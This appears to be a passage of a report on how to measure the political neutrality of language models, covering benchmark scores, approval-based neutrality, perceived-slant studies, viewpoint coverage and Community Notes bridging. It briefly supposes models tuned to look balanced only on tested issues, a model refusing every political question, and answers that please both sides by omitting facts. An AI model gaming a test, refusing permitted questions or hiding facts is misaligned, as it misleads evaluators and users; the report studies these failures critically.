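| Model after tuning | Average score | Average distance from 0 on an issue | Average on held-out issues | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced on every issue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Left on half the issues, right on the other half | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
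| Balanced only on the tested issues | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0% |
| Refuses every political question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Together, the other three columns tell the four models apart.

The average distance from zero ignores the direction of each stance, so left and right stances on different issues can't cancel out. It is useful only if the scale has a middle. If models can answer only yes or no, every stance is 1 away from zero, and every model gets the same score. Leans can still cancel out within an issue, for example if a model's essays on immigration lean left and its speeches lean right, so evaluators should also report how many texts on each issue are one-sided.

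*Held-out issues* are ones that the developer hasn't seen in the test or used for training. Rewording old questions isn't enough, because a model may have learned to be balanced on gun control without becoming more balanced on prisons. An evaluator can repeat some questions every year to measure change and add a set on new issues. If a model scores 0 on the old issues and −0.8 on comparable new ones, the old score probably reflects tuning for the test.

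GSA's plan in the March draft to keep its benchmarks secret would make this kind of tuning harder, but it would also prevent vendors and the public from checking how the government defines neutrality. A secret test could reward a model for leaning towards the views of whoever wrote the questions, and nobody outside the agency would know. GSA could publish the questions after each round so that outsiders could check them, then use new ones in the next round.

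Scores by issue are the most informative addition, because they show where a model leans and in which direction, but they need many more prompts than an average does. Anthropic's test has an average of nine pairs per topic. If a model's true rate of even-handed treatment were 95% on every topic, about 11 of the 150 topics would still have two or more uneven pairs by chance. A journalist who published a list of the model's "worst topics" would mostly be reporting noise. A hundred pairs per topic would make the list much more reliable, but the test would then need 15,000 pairs.

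### The case for a simple score

An average shows a broad change better than a long list of topic scores does. If a model is even-handed on 95% of pairs and the pairs are independent, a test of 1,350 pairs will typically measure that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. A fall to 90% would be obvious in the average, even though hardly any single topic would have enough pairs to show it. The simple quizzes that Brookings used were also enough to pick out Grok.

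A simple score is also easy to repeat. OMB acknowledges that agencies often buy models through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained them. Even if the reseller can't explain the training, an agency can run a published test on the product it is buying and repeat it whenever the vendor updates the model. The March draft would have made retesting easier by asking vendors to try to give agencies access to a new major version for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one.

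A number also makes vague duties easier to enforce. GSA's clause requires a contractor to report changes that "materially" increase bias, and the two sides could disagree about what that means. If the contract instead named a test and said that a fall of three points is material, both would know when the duty applied. The public can also follow a single score, whereas few people would read 150 separate results.

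These advantages depend on the developer not training the model for that particular test. An agency can reduce this risk by using the simple score to decide when to look more closely, and basing payment and contract termination on results for individual issues, including some the vendor hasn't seen.

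## Can neutrality be judged without a shared left-right axis?

Developers' tests rely on an American left–right axis, at least in the choice and wording of prompts. An evaluator can avoid this by taking one issue at a time and asking people on each side what they think of a model's answer. This method doesn't require the death penalty and school vouchers to divide the public along the same lines.

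### Maximum equal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose defining neutrality by how much each side of an issue approves of an answer. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂. They call this criterion *maximum equal approval*.

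The frontier is meant to exclude answers that both sides dislike equally. A refusal might score 0.3 with each side, a gap of zero, but it is not on the frontier if another answer scores 0.6 with each side.

If small changes in wording change approval only slightly, the frontier is a continuous curve along which one side's approval rises as the other's falls. If each side also likes some answers more than the other side does, the curve crosses the line s₁ = s₂ exactly once. This rule compares answers by their scores rather than by pairwise votes, so it can't produce the cycles that often leave majority rule without a stable outcome.

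Favoring equality can greatly reduce one side's score for a small gain to the other, though. Suppose one answer scores 0.62 with both sides, and another scores 0.61 with the first side and 0.90 with the second. The rule picks the first answer, which raises the first side's score by 0.01 and lowers the second's by 0.28. Stray and colleagues defend equality on the grounds that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides trusting the same source of information. They add that people who didn't know which side they would be on would choose a symmetric rule.

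To test the definition, they chose 20 US issues and framed each as a two-sided question, such as whether to favour or oppose the death penalty. They took ten prompts per issue, almost all from Reddit, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. Five models answered every prompt in about 150 words. For each prompt, GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. This produced 1,600 answers.

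The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans. Each participant stated a position on four randomly chosen issues, read one answer on each, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response". The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. In this table, "neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues where it is on the frontier |
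|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

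The two sides' average approval of the balanced answers differs by 0.01, well within the 5% that the researchers report. The equal paragraphs didn't guarantee this, since one side could have trusted AI less or found its own case badly argued. By the researchers' definition, the balanced answer was the neutral one on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer was the neutral one on more than 15%.

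A score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of people approved. It lies between "neither" and "agree", so the typical reaction was mild approval.

Each side's average approval is also only about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for an answer arguing its own case, a drop of under 10%. An overseer who cared only about average approval across the whole public would usually choose the balanced answer too. With the averages in the table, a one-sided answer does better only if its side makes up more than about 78% of the population.

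Approval dropped much more on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin". When the researchers asked people whether an answer was fair instead of whether they approved of it, the average drop was at most 2%.

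Participants never compared two answers to the same prompt, so these results don't show which one a person would choose. Someone who mildly approves of a balanced chatbot may still switch to one that agrees with them.

### Leans that vary by issue

Every model except Grok gave default answers that were more popular with liberals than with conservatives. The gap was largest for GPT-5.4, at 0.12. But on school vouchers, and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the models' default answers were more popular with conservatives.

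Grok's average gap is 0.01, the same as the balanced answer's, but this is partly because its leans on different issues cancel out. Grok's answers did better with liberals on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and better with conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. They were also less popular overall and were not the neutral answer on any issue. Averaging the gaps over issues therefore brings back the problem that measuring each issue separately was meant to solve.

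Participants' own positions give some support to treating issues separately. Stray and colleagues calculated the principal components of these positions and found that the first separates liberals from conservatives, while the second accounts for almost as much variation. Positions on labour unions and the death penalty align more closely with the second component than with the first.

However, each person answered only four of the 20 issue questions, which could make the second component look much more important than it is. Only about 3% of participants, or some 235 people, answered both questions in any given pair. Filling the gaps with the average answer, a common method, weakens every correlation. Suppose the true correlation between any two issues is 0.2, as in the earlier example of 20 issues. With complete answers, the first component is six times as large as each of the others. With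 16 of every 20 answers replaced by the average, it is only 1.65 times as large.

Stray and colleagues also report that most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. This shows that one axis doesn't determine people's positions, but it isn't evidence of a second shared axis. In the earlier population of two camps, where people take their camp's side 72% of the time, about 73% of people would give mixed answers to four questions. A better test would be whether a second axis helps predict answers the researchers set aside.

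The case for judging issues separately doesn't depend on a second axis, because the models' leans changed from issue to issue.

### Asking people about slant

In an earlier study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people which party an answer favours. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements, comparing anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

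Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as Google's. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant and made people trust the answers more.

This method needs a shared axis because people have to place every answer between two parties, but it doesn't need a list of sides for each issue. Stray and colleagues point out that the method can also reward refusals.

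The choice of measure may affect which models look balanced. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok was the most left-leaning model in a later round of the slant study, which covered models released by late summer 2025. In the approval study, Grok's average lean was close to zero. The two studies also used different Grok versions and different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

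Across the studies, people don't simply want a chatbot to take their side. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a perceived slant as higher in quality. This may be partly because people are more inclined to call an answer slanted when they dislike it.

### Counting the viewpoints

Both of these methods work with two sides. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) sets a different goal, called *Overton pluralism*, in which a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.

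Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turn this into a score:

coverage = (viewpoints whose holders feel represented) / (all viewpoints found).

In one study, 1,208 Americans each wrote down their own views on three questions from a pool of 60 and voted on other people's statements. Each group of people who voted alike counted as one viewpoint. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented them. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating of it was at least 4.

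Stray and colleagues divided people into two sides on whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the same wording and found six viewpoints. About 61% of people wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% wanted some regulation but also affirmed gun rights. An answer that represented only these two groups would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of supporters would raise the score to about 0.66.

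Across all 60 questions, the eight models' average coverage ranged from only 0.35 to 0.41. Even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any one of the models included it, coverage was 0.69.

These low scores are compatible with the high approval of balanced answers, partly because the threshold is strict. It requires a rating of 4 out of 5, which corresponds to 0.75 on the scale that Stray and colleagues use. Their balanced answers averaged 0.68 and 0.69 for approval, so if people had rated representation the same way, those answers would have counted as covering neither side.

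Coverage also depends on which questions are asked. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions. On the other 45, about subjects such as religion and family, it did worst when viewpoints were weighted by their number of supporters.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with perceived slant for seven models and found that models with more coverage tended to seem more slanted. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.41, but with seven models it would have to be about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of a trade-off. Coverage and perceived slant still differ, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone.

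A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can produce. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with *validity*, the share of the views in an answer that people actually hold or regard as defensible. If people hold six views and a model lists all six plus six invented ones, its coverage is 1 but its validity is 0.5.

### Learning the axis from disagreement

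In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, users write notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Without asking users for their politics, the system works out from these ratings who usually disagrees with whom, and publishes notes that people on both sides find helpful. Researchers call this *bridging*.

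*Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title, describes the method. It predicts user u's rating of note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,

where μ is a constant and i_u is how generous the user is. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on one axis. If both are on the same side of zero, their product raises the predicted rating, and if they are on opposite sides, it lowers it. The remaining term, i_n, measures how helpful the note is apart from this effect. The system publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

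Suppose μ is 0.3, all users are equally generous (i_u = 0), and they sit at either −1 or +1. Two notes get these average ratings:

| Note | Users at −1 | Users at +1 | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The system publishes A but not B. If 90% of B's ratings come from users at −1, B's simple average is 0.92, higher than A's, but its i_n is still 0.3. Like maximum equal approval, the method stops the larger side from winning by numbers alone. But it doesn't require equal approval from both sides, since a note rated 1.0 by one side and 0.6 by the other also has an i_n of 0.5.

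The real system estimates all these numbers at once and penalises large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that the penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on f_n, so the model tends to attribute ratings to users' viewpoints. The penalty on i_n also lowers i_n for notes with few ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If we ignore the other terms, a note whose i_n would settle at 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40.

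A system that looks for agreement between sides needs enough people from each side to take part, which matters for small groups. Notes in Greek script have a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) find in *Two Fault Lines* that the gap in publication rates disappears after adjusting for the number of ratings.

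### A second fault line

Community Notes derives its axis from the ratings, but its designers chose to use only one axis to avoid overfitting a small dataset. The system now has about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, so that reason is much weaker.

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model with two axes to 212.9 million ratings. To test whether the second axis was real, they took a smaller, more recent release of the data and compared models with different numbers of axes on ratings left out of the fitting.

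| Number of axes | Typical error on left-out ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

The second axis clearly improves the predictions, and the third barely does. The share of variance would have been a poor guide to how many axes are useful, because when the researchers shuffled the ratings, a two-axis model still divided the variance equally between its axes, although neither helped to predict anything. The near-equal components in the approval study need the same caution.

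They also estimated users' positions without the notes about COVID and Ukraine, then predicted how users rated those notes. A second axis reduced the error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first axis did. Users therefore seem to disagree in a second way that is consistent across topics.

The first axis appears to be left-right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest along it. They did not measure trust directly, and part of the axis may reflect region or language. The second axis in the COVID and Ukraine test was also only weakly related to the second axis in the main analysis, so the two may measure different things.

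X rarely publishes notes that divide people along this second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divide left from right, it published 71.5% of those nearest zero on the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it.

Adding a second axis to the model wouldn't by itself close this gap. Suppose users who trust institutions rate a note 1.0 and users who don't rate it 0.2, with left and right equally represented in both groups. On a left–right axis, both sides give it an average of 0.6, so it looks mediocre to everyone. A two-axis model shows that half the users find it excellent, but i_n is 0.3 in both models, so X wouldn't publish the note. In the data, these notes also have a low i_n with one axis or two, though some of them may simply be less helpful.

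X would have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which would be more permissive.

A rule that checks each axis separately would also depend on the choice of axes, as issue-by-issue voting does. For example, a note at (0.4, 0.4) would pass a rule that rejects anything more than 0.5 from zero on either axis. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same note is at (0.57, 0) and fails, even though every predicted rating stays the same. Andreou and Sirivianos fix the rotation by making the first axis the direction in which notes vary most. This direction is very stable in their main data, but choosing it is still a convention.

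### Who decides what the sides are?

Judging each issue separately removes the shared axis, but maximum equal approval still reduces every issue to two sides. A side's average can hide a dissatisfied minority within it. If 80% of one side rate an answer 0.75 and the other 20% rate it 0.40, the side's average is 0.68, the same as conservatives' average rating for balanced answers.

The definition can handle more than two groups, and Stray and colleagues suggest finding them by *proportionally representative clustering*. If an answer has room for k positions, this method guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With two positions, a group needs half the population. The 5% with mixed views on guns would need 20 positions to be guaranteed representation, which leaves seven or eight words for each position under a 150-word limit.

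Someone also has to choose the issues and word the questions. Stray and colleagues picked their 20 issues by hand, guided by the slant study and by polls on the problems Americans consider most important. For guns, they considered three common survey questions and adapted the one about gun rights and gun control. They suggest using surveys or legislators' votes to find divisive issues instead, although researchers would still have to decide which surveys and votes to use.

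### Approval is not accuracy

An answer can please both sides by leaving out a fact. Suppose one side believes a false claim. An answer that corrects it scores 0.40 with that side and 0.75 with the other, while an answer that avoids the subject scores 0.65 with both. Under maximum equal approval, the answer that avoids the subject would be selected over the one that corrects the false claim.

Stray and colleagues expect the rule to favour accuracy in practice, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, but they leave this as a hypothesis for future work. It is more plausible when the other side can recognise the error than when both sides share it or neither notices what is missing. They also reject a chatbot that avoids influencing anyone, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. The example shows that their own rule could sometimes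 reward hiding such facts too.

The study covers questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and excludes questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. But policy questions usually involve both. People may disagree about a $15 minimum wage because they value different things or because they expect different effects on jobs.

Ratings of perceived slant don't measure accuracy either. Harrison quotes Hall as saying that neutrality is "not a panacea", since people may see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as biased. Hall gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left the answer up to each individual. An evaluator who judges neutrality by approval or perceived slant therefore needs a separate test of accuracy.
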